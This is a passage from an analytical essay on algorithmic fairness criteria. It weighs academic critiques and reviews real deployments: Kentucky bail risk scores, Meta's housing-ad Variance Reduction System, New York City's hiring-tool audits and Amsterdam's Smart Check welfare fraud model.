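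Fazelpour and Lipton recommend starting with people's actual complaints, finding out what causes them and working out who should act. They treat ideals as hypotheses about what might help, which people should revise if they don't help. In the loan example, this could lead to better records or a public loan guarantee instead of a new threshold. This seems right as a guide to policy, but it helps less when a bank has to choose a threshold today.

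In *Fairness*, Vredenburgh (2022) regards calibration as a compelling form of fairness because it treats like cases alike. But Vredenburgh also argues that fairness has no value without just background institutions, so other values of justice should come first in an unjust society. Putting those values first is plausible, but "no value" seems too strong. If the bank refused a loan to a woman in group A and lent to someone in group B with the same risk, she would have a good complaint no matter how unjust the rest of society was.

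### What survey participants prefer

Some researchers have tried to choose between the criteria by asking the public. For *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), Srivastava, Heidari and Krause recruited 100 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge predictions of crime and 100 to judge predictions of skin cancer. Each test showed ten people of different races and sexes, their actual outcomes, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants said which algorithm was more discriminatory. A program chose up to 20 tests for each participant to identify which of four criteria best matched their answers.

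| Best match | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| Equal share of mistakes among those flagged | 2% | 0% |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| No clear match | 14% | 24% |

This surprised the researchers, who had predicted that most people would prefer equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for medicine. The participants were younger and much more liberal than Americans in general (74% were liberal, compared with 33% nationally), although liberals and conservatives gave similar answers about crime. In a smaller version that displayed the gaps under all four criteria, statistical parity matched the responses of 17 of 20 people for crime but only 9 of 20 for cancer, which Srivastava and colleagues incorrectly describe as a majority.

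The wording may have influenced the results, since "discriminatory" draws attention to differences between groups. When the researchers let accuracy vary and asked which algorithm was morally more desirable, participants gave accuracy more weight than equality if the stakes were high.

Saxena and colleagues (2018) asked about loans and, as Srivastava and colleagues report, found a different preference, for approving people in proportion to their chance of being the best choice. That idea is closer to calibration. But the study compared three versions of individual fairness, so statistical parity wasn't an option. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) cites research on lay perceptions to support using statistical parity as its measure. People's preferences may well depend on the setting and the question.

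Srivastava and colleagues argue that the most appropriate criterion is the one that matches people's idea of fairness in a given context. But people can be wrong about what is fair, as many Americans were when they thought it fair to refuse mortgages because of race. Surveys also tend to capture first reactions. One participant wrote afterwards, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?", and someone who thought about that question for longer might have answered the survey differently.

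Public opinion affects whether people will accept a system, and it should play a part in deciding how institutions treat them. Roemer proposed that each society decide democratically what its members should be held responsible for. The people affected could at least object during the debate before such a vote, though voters can also be wrong about fairness.

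## What do formal criteria leave out?

Some critics think researchers go wrong before they choose a criterion, when they turn a question about how institutions should treat people into a condition on a classifier. Different versions of this complaint need different answers. Better data on judges might satisfy a critic who thinks analysts ignore what judges do with risk scores, but not one who thinks courts should never jail people for crimes they haven't committed.

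### The algorithm and the court

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, start from abstraction, the practice of describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it, so that engineers can build it once and use it anywhere. Judging a risk score this way ignores the other factors that help determine whether a defendant goes home, which is what she cares about. Selbst and colleagues hold that fairness and justice belong to social and legal systems, and that applying the words to a tool on its own is a category error.

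Suppose a tool recommends release for 70% of harmless white defendants and 70% of harmless Black defendants, so its false positive rates are equal. Judges jail everyone the tool flags as dangerous. They accept 90% of its recommendations to release white defendants, but only 60% of its recommendations to release Black defendants. As a result, 63% of harmless white defendants are released, compared with 42% of harmless Black defendants. The tool's false positive rates are still equal, but they don't measure what happened to the defendants.

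Something similar seems to have happened in Kentucky, where white defendants gained more from risk scores mainly because rural judges relaxed bail more than urban ones. Within a county, according to the study that Narayanan quotes, both racial groups saw similar increases in release. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides? How algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail* reproduces the questions the state used from March 2011. A score of up to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high.

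A racial gap in release rates can appear even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike. If rural judges raise release rates by 15 percentage points and urban judges by 5, and 80% of white defendants but 20% of Black defendants appear in rural courts, the release rate rises by 13 points for white defendants and 7 points for Black defendants.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute instead blames Kentucky judges' willingness to override lenient advice for Black defendants, and adds that Virginia judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. The two accounts of Kentucky differ on whether judges treated similar defendants alike, but in both, the judges' responses to the advice determined who benefited.

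Judges' decisions also depend on the recommendation that accompanies a prediction. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an explicit recommendation in only some cases. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to judges, who can share the blame if someone they release commits a crime. If so, a state could change who goes to jail by rewording its recommendations, even if everyone's score stayed the same.

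Most places let judges ignore a risk assessment's recommendations, and RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that they often do. In one study that Narayanan cites, 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they had information it lacked. Other judges override a score because they think a young defendant is less to blame.

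A defender of formal criteria can accept the Kentucky evidence and apply the criteria to judges' decisions instead of the scores. A court can check, county by county, how often defendants with the same score were released in each group. The developer can't promise the result in advance because it depends on judges the developer doesn't control. The evidence therefore counts against fairness guarantees for software, but not against using the same criteria to measure court decisions.

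Selbst and colleagues also warn against moving a criterion from one institution to another. When an employer screens résumés, letting an unqualified applicant through wastes a little time, while rejecting a qualified one ends her chance at the job. In a bail court, wrongly flagging a harmless person can put him in jail. Software that equalized false positive rates in both settings would address the more serious error in court but the less serious one in hiring.

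A score can change an institution's aims. Selbst and colleagues list seven traditional purposes of punishment, including deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution. A risk score is mainly relevant to one of them, keeping dangerous people away from the public. A judge who sees the score before every sentencing may give that purpose more weight, and comparing error rates between groups would not reveal the change.

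### What "risk" and "fairness" refer to

An analyst who studies the whole court still has to rely on measurements. *Measurement and Fairness*, by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, uses a distinction from the social sciences between a construct, such as socioeconomic status or the risk of reoffending, and the recorded quantity that stands in for it. Because nobody can observe a construct directly, someone has to choose what to record instead, and Jacobs and Wallach want people to test that choice before they rely on it.

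One test of a measurement is whether it stays stable when the thing it measures hasn't changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Universal Credit, a British benefits system, had a similar fault. It added up wages received within a one-month window, so someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. If pay dates are unrelated to race and sex, comparing people by race or sex would not expose the mistake.

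A measurement should also capture what it is meant to measure. Arrests are a poor measure of reoffending because some crimes lead to no arrest and innocent people can be arrested. Social scientists often check a new measurement against an established one, but Jacobs and Wallach point out that two tools based on arrests could agree closely because they share the same defect.

These problems affect every criterion that uses a recorded outcome, including equalized odds and calibration. They also affect individual fairness, because its similarity metric is a measurement. Statistical parity avoids some of them by comparing only decisions, but it still needs a record of each person's race or sex, and people also disagree about how to define those categories.

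Jacobs and Wallach treat fairness as a construct whose meaning people dispute. The philosopher Richard Arneson describes four conceptions of equal opportunity, and Jacobs and Wallach think the usual comparisons between groups could express one or two of them at most. On their account, the dispute between ProPublica and the makers of COMPAS was about values, not rival measurements of the same thing, and arguing in statistics made it harder for the people most affected to join in.

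In American discrimination law, whether a decision is legal can depend on facts that a comparison of outcomes leaves out. Firing someone because of her race is illegal, but firing her for another reason may be legal, and the two cases look identical in a table of outcomes. Selbst and colleagues also note that the four-fifths rule is only the first step in a dispute over a hiring test. The employer can answer that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The worker can then show that the employer refused to use an equally effective alternative that discriminates less.

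These examples are a problem mainly for criteria based only on results. Causal criteria are meant to represent the reason for a decision, though they have other difficulties. Formal methods can also help with the last step of the legal test, because training models under different constraints can show whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

### Decisions that may be wrong at any error rate

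Narayanan asks whether it would be just to jail people on the basis of COMPAS scores if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Some legal scholars call such detention "precrime" because it is meant to prevent an offence, not to punish one. Critics say that this fails to respect people as responsible agents, who may still choose not to offend. If a court detains everyone with at least a 25% risk, and the scores are calibrated, three out of four people at the threshold would not have committed the crime. Better predictions could reduce that share, but defendants could still object that they haven't done anything yet.

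Narayanan leaves the question open. A defender of preventive detention could point out that states quarantine people who have done nothing wrong, and that judges detained defendants they considered dangerous long before they had software. The defender could then argue that if that practice is acceptable, a more accurate version should be too.

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Narayanan make a broader case against using machine learning to predict people's futures and making decisions about them on that basis, which they call predictive optimization. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, picked eight important applications, and concluded that the same objections applied to each. These include badly chosen targets, worse predictions for some groups, the cost of proper appeals, the difficulty of predicting many social outcomes,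 and people's tendency to change their behaviour to suit an algorithm. They want developers to have to prove that such a system should exist.

Another objection is that good predictions don't always lead to good decisions. In an example from Narayanan, two students are both likely to drop out of college, one because she is struggling and the other because he wants to start a company. Suppose that each has a 60% risk, and that academic counselling would lower hers to 30% and his to 58%. A college that allocated counselling by risk would treat them the same, even if its risk scores were perfectly calibrated. It would do better to estimate how much counselling would help each student. Formal methods can be used for this too, though it is harder than predicting who will drop out.

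The objection to jailing people for predicted acts applies whichever fairness criterion a court adopts, because all the criteria regulate how the practice affects different people, not whether it is allowed. A formal rule can still address the objection. "Nobody goes to jail on a prediction alone" is as precise as equalized odds, but it concerns what the state owes each defendant and doesn't compare groups.

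### Formal and substantive fairness

Green and Hu, in *The Myth in the Methodology* (2018), argue that a field committed to statistical metrics and historical data is poorly equipped for political and ethical questions. They say that even accurate and calibrated predictions of reoffending can perpetuate past discrimination by punishing Black people for the circumstances they have had to live in.

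Green later developed this into a contrast between formal and substantive fairness. Formal fairness concerns whether a single decision treats people consistently, while substantive fairness also concerns why some groups come to the decision worse off and what it does to them. Green recommends reducing the inequalities behind those differences, as well as the number and stakes of decisions that penalise people for them. In the pretrial case, a government could invest in the neighbourhoods where arrests are most common, and courts could detain fewer people for less time.

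Making the consequences of a classification less severe can reduce a disparity in harm without changing the error rates, so an audit of error rates alone would not detect the improvement. Suppose every defendant COMPAS flagged in Broward County spent 30 days in jail. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants would spend an average of 13.5 days in jail and white defendants about 7. If every flagged defendant spent two days in jail instead, the averages would fall to 0.9 and about 0.5.

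The average number of days lost is itself a formal measure, so Green's argument counts against measures that stop at a single decision, but not against those that track what happens to people afterward. It also doesn't settle whether a court should correct its scores while it waits for larger reforms. Some critics think small corrections delay those reforms. Narayanan says this is hard to test, so it would be a weak reason to leave a correctable bias in place.

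### Is algorithmic fairness a category error?

Narayanan co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness criteria and calls the experience "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, he judges the field by its effects and finds only a few successes. Amazon abandoned a résumé screener that was biased against women, and a British police force changed a risk tool after complaints that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. He thinks most other harms have one of three root causes, and that a fairer algorithm would not remove any of them.

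Formal criteria leave out whether the institution was already failing before it adopted an algorithm. Employers often have no good way to tell who will do a job well. Narayanan suspects that hiring software helps them avoid admitting this, and he calls algorithmic fairness in such a setting "a bandage for a bandage". Applicants for jobs in shops and call centres have to answer recorded questions or play computer games for an automated assessor, while employers rarely use such tests to hire the engineers who build them. The burden therefore falls mostly on people with lower incomes. The usual criteria can't measure this disparity because they compare only people assessed by the same system, which excludes most of the engineers.

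Another root cause is the lack of explanations and appeals, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

Third, formal criteria leave out political disagreement. In 2016 Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost and efficiency, and Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in one. Narayanan considers this unjust, but he doubts that scholars can work out how large a gap is acceptable or how much of the country's past injustice Amazon has to remedy. One could write a fairness criterion to support almost any answer. He wants the public to decide, and he thinks scholars who favour redistribution should try to change public opinion. In his view, fairness metrics appealed to reformers partly because they seemed to avoid a political fight.

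This is plausible for delivery services but less plausible as a general rule. Discrimination law exists partly because majorities sometimes treat minorities badly, and a defendant with a good complaint shouldn't have to wait until most voters agree with her. Narayanan could reply that the law came out of a political struggle and needs public support to last.

His argument about values draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom's 1959 account of how officials make policy. Lindblom thought that officials could not first rank their values and then look for the policy that best serves them, as the usual model assumes, because how much of one value people will give up for another depends on what they would lose in the particular case. A court might be willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime when it is jailing a few dozen, but not when it is jailing a tenth of a neighbourhood's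 young men. Officials therefore discover their priorities by comparing specific policies, and they often agree on a policy without agreeing on why it is best.

A learning algorithm needs a goal before it can start. Narayanan worries that the most persistent party will set that goal, or that engineers will pick whatever is easiest to compute. People who allocate donated organs, for example, may want to save as many years of life as possible, but may also think that some patients have a stronger claim to an organ. Narayanan says that algorithms have favoured saving years of life, and that this major change in medical ethics seems to have happened without much public debate.

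A policy that pursues a single goal can neglect other values, as COVID-19 vaccination shows. According to one study, giving scarce vaccines first to the most socially active people would save vastly more lives than starting with the oldest. But that policy could reward risk-taking and would neglect a duty to protect the frail. Wang and colleagues think the policy the United States adopted balanced several values well.

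Narayanan proposes that researchers study "algorithmic bureaucracies", organisations that use software to make or apply policy. He uses "bureaucracy" neutrally and includes private companies. In a traditional bureaucracy, officials settle goals and policies together, and front-line staff apply the policies to individual people. In an algorithmic one, someone has to state the goals explicitly, and software does some of the remaining work. Fairness depends on all of these stages and on how they fit together.

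This widens the range of possible reforms. For instance, an organisation might do better to spend less on prediction. Suppose a welfare office has $1 million and gives $1,000 to each family it helps. If it chooses families by a simple rule, it can help 1,000, including 600 of the neediest. If it spends $200,000 on a predictive model, it can help only 800. Even if the model raises the share of needy families from 60% to 70%, the office will help only 560 needy families. Juan Carlos Perdomo has shown that, under certain conditions, expanding access does more good than improving predictions.

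Formal criteria also leave open how much discretion front-line staff should have. Viana Ferguson, a former Facebook moderator, came across a photograph of a white family with a Black child, captioned "a home is not a ...". The caption plainly meant the child, but she couldn't persuade her manager to remove the post because the rules didn't cover insults that depended on a picture and caption together. An official with discretion can use an unfamiliar case to improve her understanding of a policy, while an ordinary classifier applies the boundary it has already learned, sometimes with great confidence. Narayanan imagines better systems that could explain decisions, correct errors in a person's record and pass unusual cases to a human. Error rates would capture only part of these systems' fairness, so researchers would also have to study how they deal with people.

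Narayanan uses "category error", a phrase Selbst and colleagues had already used in 2019, to mean treating a statistic about an algorithm as a judgment of the whole decision-making system. He is less opposed to formal methods than his essay's title suggests, since he recommends explicit goals and more cost–benefit analysis, both of which would add mathematics.

Lindblom's argument applies to any formula that fixes in advance how much of one value to trade for another. But it allows for formulas that help officials compare policies, as in Hardt and colleagues' comparison of lending policies. Officials who saw such results before choosing a criterion would be doing roughly what Lindblom described. Narayanan suggests combining the discussion of values with building and evaluating models.

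### Formal criteria as diagnosis

The volume that contains Narayanan's essay pairs it with "Can We Make Algorithms Fair?" by Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli explain in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that she considers fair algorithms a morally important aim but argues that no AI system can be "absolutely and wholly fair". Someone who accepts this can still make a classifier fairer in a particular respect, such as how often it refuses reliable members of group A, but shouldn't call the result fair without qualification.

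Rediet Abebe and colleagues offer a more direct defence in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020). They think formal work can be useful even when it doesn't solve a social problem. It can diagnose injustice by measuring it, as the study of the hospital algorithm did when it compared the health of patients with equal scores and revealed a bias that doctors had mostly left uncorrected. Formal work can also force people to state the goals of a decision. A proof can show that a technical fix won't work, as the impossibility theorem showed that better engineering couldn't satisfy every criterion. A biased algorithm can also draw new attention to an old injustice. Alice Xiang, who heads AI ethics at Sony, similarly describes AI as a reflection of society from which people can learn.

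The argument about stating goals is especially strong when the alternative is unexplained human judgment. Christian, in *How Should a Society Be?*, observes that societies keep values like equal opportunity "deliberately vague", but have to define them numerically to say whether a model is fair. He finds this promising. A court that sets a threshold on a calibrated score has said how many harmless people it would jail to prevent one crime, which a judge who relies on intuition never has to do.

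Jacobs and Wallach's worry that mathematics hides such choices is also reasonable. A defendant learns nothing from a threshold buried in a vendor's code, but he and his neighbours could object if the court announced that it was willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime. Formalization makes a choice easier to state, but someone still has to publish it in terms that the people affected can understand.

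Selbst and colleagues raise the related concern that writing a contested idea of fairness into code means taking a side. So does writing it into a statute or any other policy. But legislatures can amend statutes and courts can reinterpret them, so the objection is strongest when nobody affected by an algorithm can challenge its rules or get them changed. Selbst and colleagues don't reject mathematical definitions altogether, but they suggest asking which group's problem each definition solves and who had a say in choosing it.

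Diagnosis also requires more statistical care than many audits take. Ferrara criticizes comparing a single figure with a fixed limit, such as four fifths. Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants overall but only 5 of the 10 in a small subgroup. The ratio of the two rates is 0.71, so the lender fails, although a lender that gave every applicant the same 70% chance would approve five or fewer of the ten about 15% of the time. In a subgroup of 1,000, an approval rate of 60% gives a ratio of 0.86, so the lender passes, even though a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. Ferrara instead uses hypothesis tests that account for group size and show when there is too little data to draw a conclusion.

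Another of Ferrara's tests examines how a model reaches its decisions. It calculates how much each feature contributed to each person's result, then trains a second model to predict people's group from those contributions. If the predictions are better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently, even if it gives both the same share of favourable decisions. Narayanan's comment that the field focuses on relative notions of discrimination still applies, since the test compares groups, but it compares more than their outcomes.

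Narayanan agrees that formal criteria are useful for diagnosis. He and his co-authors regard equal error rates as a meaningful measure, but they say that fairness metrics should only alert people to possible discrimination and never serve as constraints. That seems too strict, because a constraint may be the right remedy when a diagnosis finds that the algorithm itself is causing the problem. One of his own examples of partial success is a system Facebook introduced to narrow demographic differences between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who saw it. This is in effect a parity constraint, and it is reasonable for job or housing advertisements, since people can't apply for a job they never hear about.

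## What happened when institutions applied the criteria?

Meta, Facebook's parent company, is one of the few companies to have agreed, under court supervision, to meet a numerical parity target for its advertising system. The US government sued Meta in June 2022 and settled within a week. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged that the algorithms that determine who sees housing advertisements relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, then the legal maximum, and agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System".

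### Meta's housing advertisements

"Variance" here means the distance between two audiences. Suppose men and women each receive half of all the advertisements shown to an advertiser's target users, but men receive only 40% of the showings of a particular housing advertisement. The variance by sex is then ½(|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|), or 10%. Dwork and colleagues used the same statistical distance, and keeping it small is a form of statistical parity.

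Meta and the government agreed on the targets in January 2023. Of the housing advertisements shown at least 1,000 times, 91.7% must have a variance of no more than 10% by sex, and 81% must have a variance of no more than 10% by race. Meta estimates users' race from their surnames and postcodes. When an advertisement's audience diverges from the baseline, the system raises or lowers Meta's bids for the advertiser in the auctions that decide which advertisement each user sees.

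In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, one with the system and one without. The advertisements were for things other than housing, such as hair products and university courses, and the researchers switched the system on by labelling one of each pair as housing. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. The improvement is probably real, but the method slightly overstates it. The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the adjusted advertisements, whose audiences were therefore bound to be close to it on average.

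The adjusted advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people and cost the advertiser 12% more per person reached. In four of the six tests with the hair product, both groups being compared saw less of the advertisement. Philosophers worry about this kind of levelling down, and the settlement doesn't prohibit it. But parity didn't require it. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an advertisement's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost less.

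The target's wording leaves other gaps. It counts showings rather than people, so an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times counts as evenly split between men and women. It also gives every advertisement the same weight, however often it is shown. Using political advertisements as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that Meta could meet the target for race while ignoring the largest 19% of advertisements, which account for 79% of all showings. They don't claim Meta does this. However, the outside reviewer, whom Meta pays, works only from figures Meta supplies.

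Meta also chose to apply the system to job and credit advertisements, where it had much less effect. The hair advertisement's audience was 60–65% Black without the system, 43–44% when the advertisement was labelled as housing, and 55–60% when it was labelled as a job or credit offer. The settlement's targets cover only housing, so the most likely explanation is that Meta accepts larger gaps where it has no target to meet. Upturn's *Evaluating Meta’s Variance Reduction System* (2025) adds that the system ignores disability, national origin and combinations of traits. When the Justice Department announced the targets, it said that court oversight would last until June 27, 2026.

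### New York's hiring audits

New York City requires employers to publish a parity statistic but not to reach any particular value. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which has applied in practice since July 2023, bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The auditor must calculate an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In the city's own example, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. Auditors must also compare men with women, and combined groups such as Hispanic women and white men.

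Under Local Law 144, an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 could publish that figure and keep using the tool, unless another law prohibited this. The law's record therefore can't show what would happen if employers had to satisfy statistical parity.

Few employers have published audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for them and found them for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although nearly all of these companies use software to handle applications. They explain that an earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), was named for the difficulty of interpreting missing audits. The law applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation.

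In the 13 audit reports collected for that earlier study, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. These results can both be true because each audit reports many ratios. If an audit had 20 independent ratios, each with a 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio would be 56%.

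Missing data make many of the published ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. The city's example has 250 such applicants. If all of them were Black and the tool had rejected them all, it would have selected 170 of 640 Black applicants, and the ratio would be 0.51 instead of 0.84. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else, the figure would be 28%.

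Another problem is the rule for tools that score applicants without selecting them. The auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, regardless of where the employer sets its cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but 18 of the top 20 are men. The official impact ratio is 1, but an employer who interviews only the top 20 will select 18% of the men and 2% of the women, a ratio of 0.11.

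The law also lets auditors use artificial test data when there are too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores give every group roughly the same rate, regardless of how the tool scores real applicants.

The city did little to catch such problems. According to a December 2025 report by the state comptroller, summarised in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same documents. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the responsible department. The department has accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and it has a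 new commissioner, more money and more staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told businesses in November to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general.

Most of these failures come from weak enforcement and a loosely written law, so they provide little evidence about whether statistical parity is a good criterion. Better records and a comparison at the employer's real cutoff would correct the worst of them.

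### Statistical parity in American law

The 0.8 figure comes from the four-fifths rule in the 1978 federal hiring guidelines. Under the rule, agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, which just passes. With 39 women, the ratio would be 0.78, and the employer might have to explain its test.

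The employer can keep the test if the explanation is good enough, as Selbst and colleagues noted. The rule is part of disparate impact doctrine, under which a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be illegal even if nobody intended it. The Supreme Court accepted the doctrine for employment in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. American law has therefore long used statistical parity in roughly the way Fleisher recommends, as evidence that calls for an explanation.

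The law also limits what an employer can do about a gap. It prohibits disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait, and the 1991 statute forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race or sex. Hardt and colleagues' correction sets different thresholds for different groups, so an American employer that set thresholds this way by race or sex when selecting applicants would be breaking the law. It is safer to change the test itself, for example by dropping a question that widens the gap but doesn't help predict performance.

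In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that told federal agencies to stop prioritizing enforcement of disparate impact rules and to start repealing them. According to the order, disparate impact liability pushes employers to take race into account to avoid lawsuits. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close its pending disparate impact cases by the end of September 2025. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact by organisations that receive federal money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the doctrine from its fair lending rules, and the lawsuit filed in October 2026 concerns its later changes to those rules.

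An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate impact claims themselves. Derek Mobley's case against Workday includes one for age discrimination. But an applicant rarely knows how often a tool rejects other people, which is why agencies that could demand records mattered so much. Local laws that make employers publish selection rates could provide some of this information, if cities enforced them.

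The order's argument has some force against employers who equalize selection rates only to avoid lawsuits, but it is weaker as a case against investigating unequal rates. An agency that stops looking at unequal selection rates will find fewer tests that are both harmful and useless, and the order offers no other way to find them.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to do more than Meta or New York's employers. It chose its own fairness criterion, corrected its model to meet that criterion, and checked the result on real applicants. The fullest accounts are Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), both from a joint investigation by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

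When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the year the Dutch childcare benefits scandal became public, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those it did, and be less biased than the caseworkers.

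The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and likely proxies for them such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that lets people see how each feature affects the score, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The city would investigate anyone who scored above 0.56.

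For its fairness criterion, the city compared the share of everyone in each group whom the model flagged by mistake, which Lighthouse calls the "false positive share". Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They rejected comparing the share of flags that were wrong because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. The table shows the original model's results by citizenship.

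| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who did not merit investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. The city's measure equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that did not merit investigation, which by these figures was 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of each group, it would meet the city's criterion, but its false positive rates would be 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for the others. An applicant who had filled in everything correctly would still be more likely to be flagged if she wasn't Dutch.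 The city's measure suits the idea that groups should share a burden equally, but the false positive rate better reflects that applicant's complaint.

In 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications, in a trial that did not affect the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they automate a decision. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

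The data scientists then reweighted the training data. Suppose the records contain 50 Western applicants, 20 of whom merited investigation, and 50 non-Western applicants, 30 of whom did. The standard method counts each of the 20 as 1.25 cases and each of the 30 as 0.83. Among applicants who did not merit investigation, it counts each Western applicant as 0.83 and each non-Western applicant as 1.25. Half of each group then counts as meriting investigation, so the model is less likely to associate signs of foreign origin with error. This in effect assumes that the groups really have equal base rates. The assumption is reasonable if earlier investigators were harder on non-Western applicants, but the city had no independent way to check.

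On the test data, reweighting made the two groups' shares of mistaken flags almost equal. But the gap in how often flags were wrong grew, as did a gap the city had not examined, in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The theorem shows only that the gaps can't all be zero when base rates differ, so Lighthouse overstates it in saying that reducing one kind of gap must always widen another. In the loan example, equalizing the error rates also shrank the gap in refusal rates, from 50 percentage points to 4.5.

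People on welfare had objected much earlier. In 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates. Their criticism led the designers to use fewer features and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, because it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain districts. He also thought it was wrong in principle to judge people by such predictions. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

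The mid-2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications with errors. Lighthouse says the model replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, but according to the other account, a person also reviewed each application, so it is unclear how direct the comparison was. The biases also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others.

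The model flagged too many people because a threshold that suited the training data was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. Raising the threshold would have solved that problem. Nobody has fully explained the reversal, and some of it may have been chance. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a gap that large would arise about one time in six even if the model treated the sexes alike. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the gap would arise only about one time in thirty.

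The project's manager wanted another year of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city went back to its caseworkers, whose biases it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called going back to them "a bit like no decision". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for consultants.

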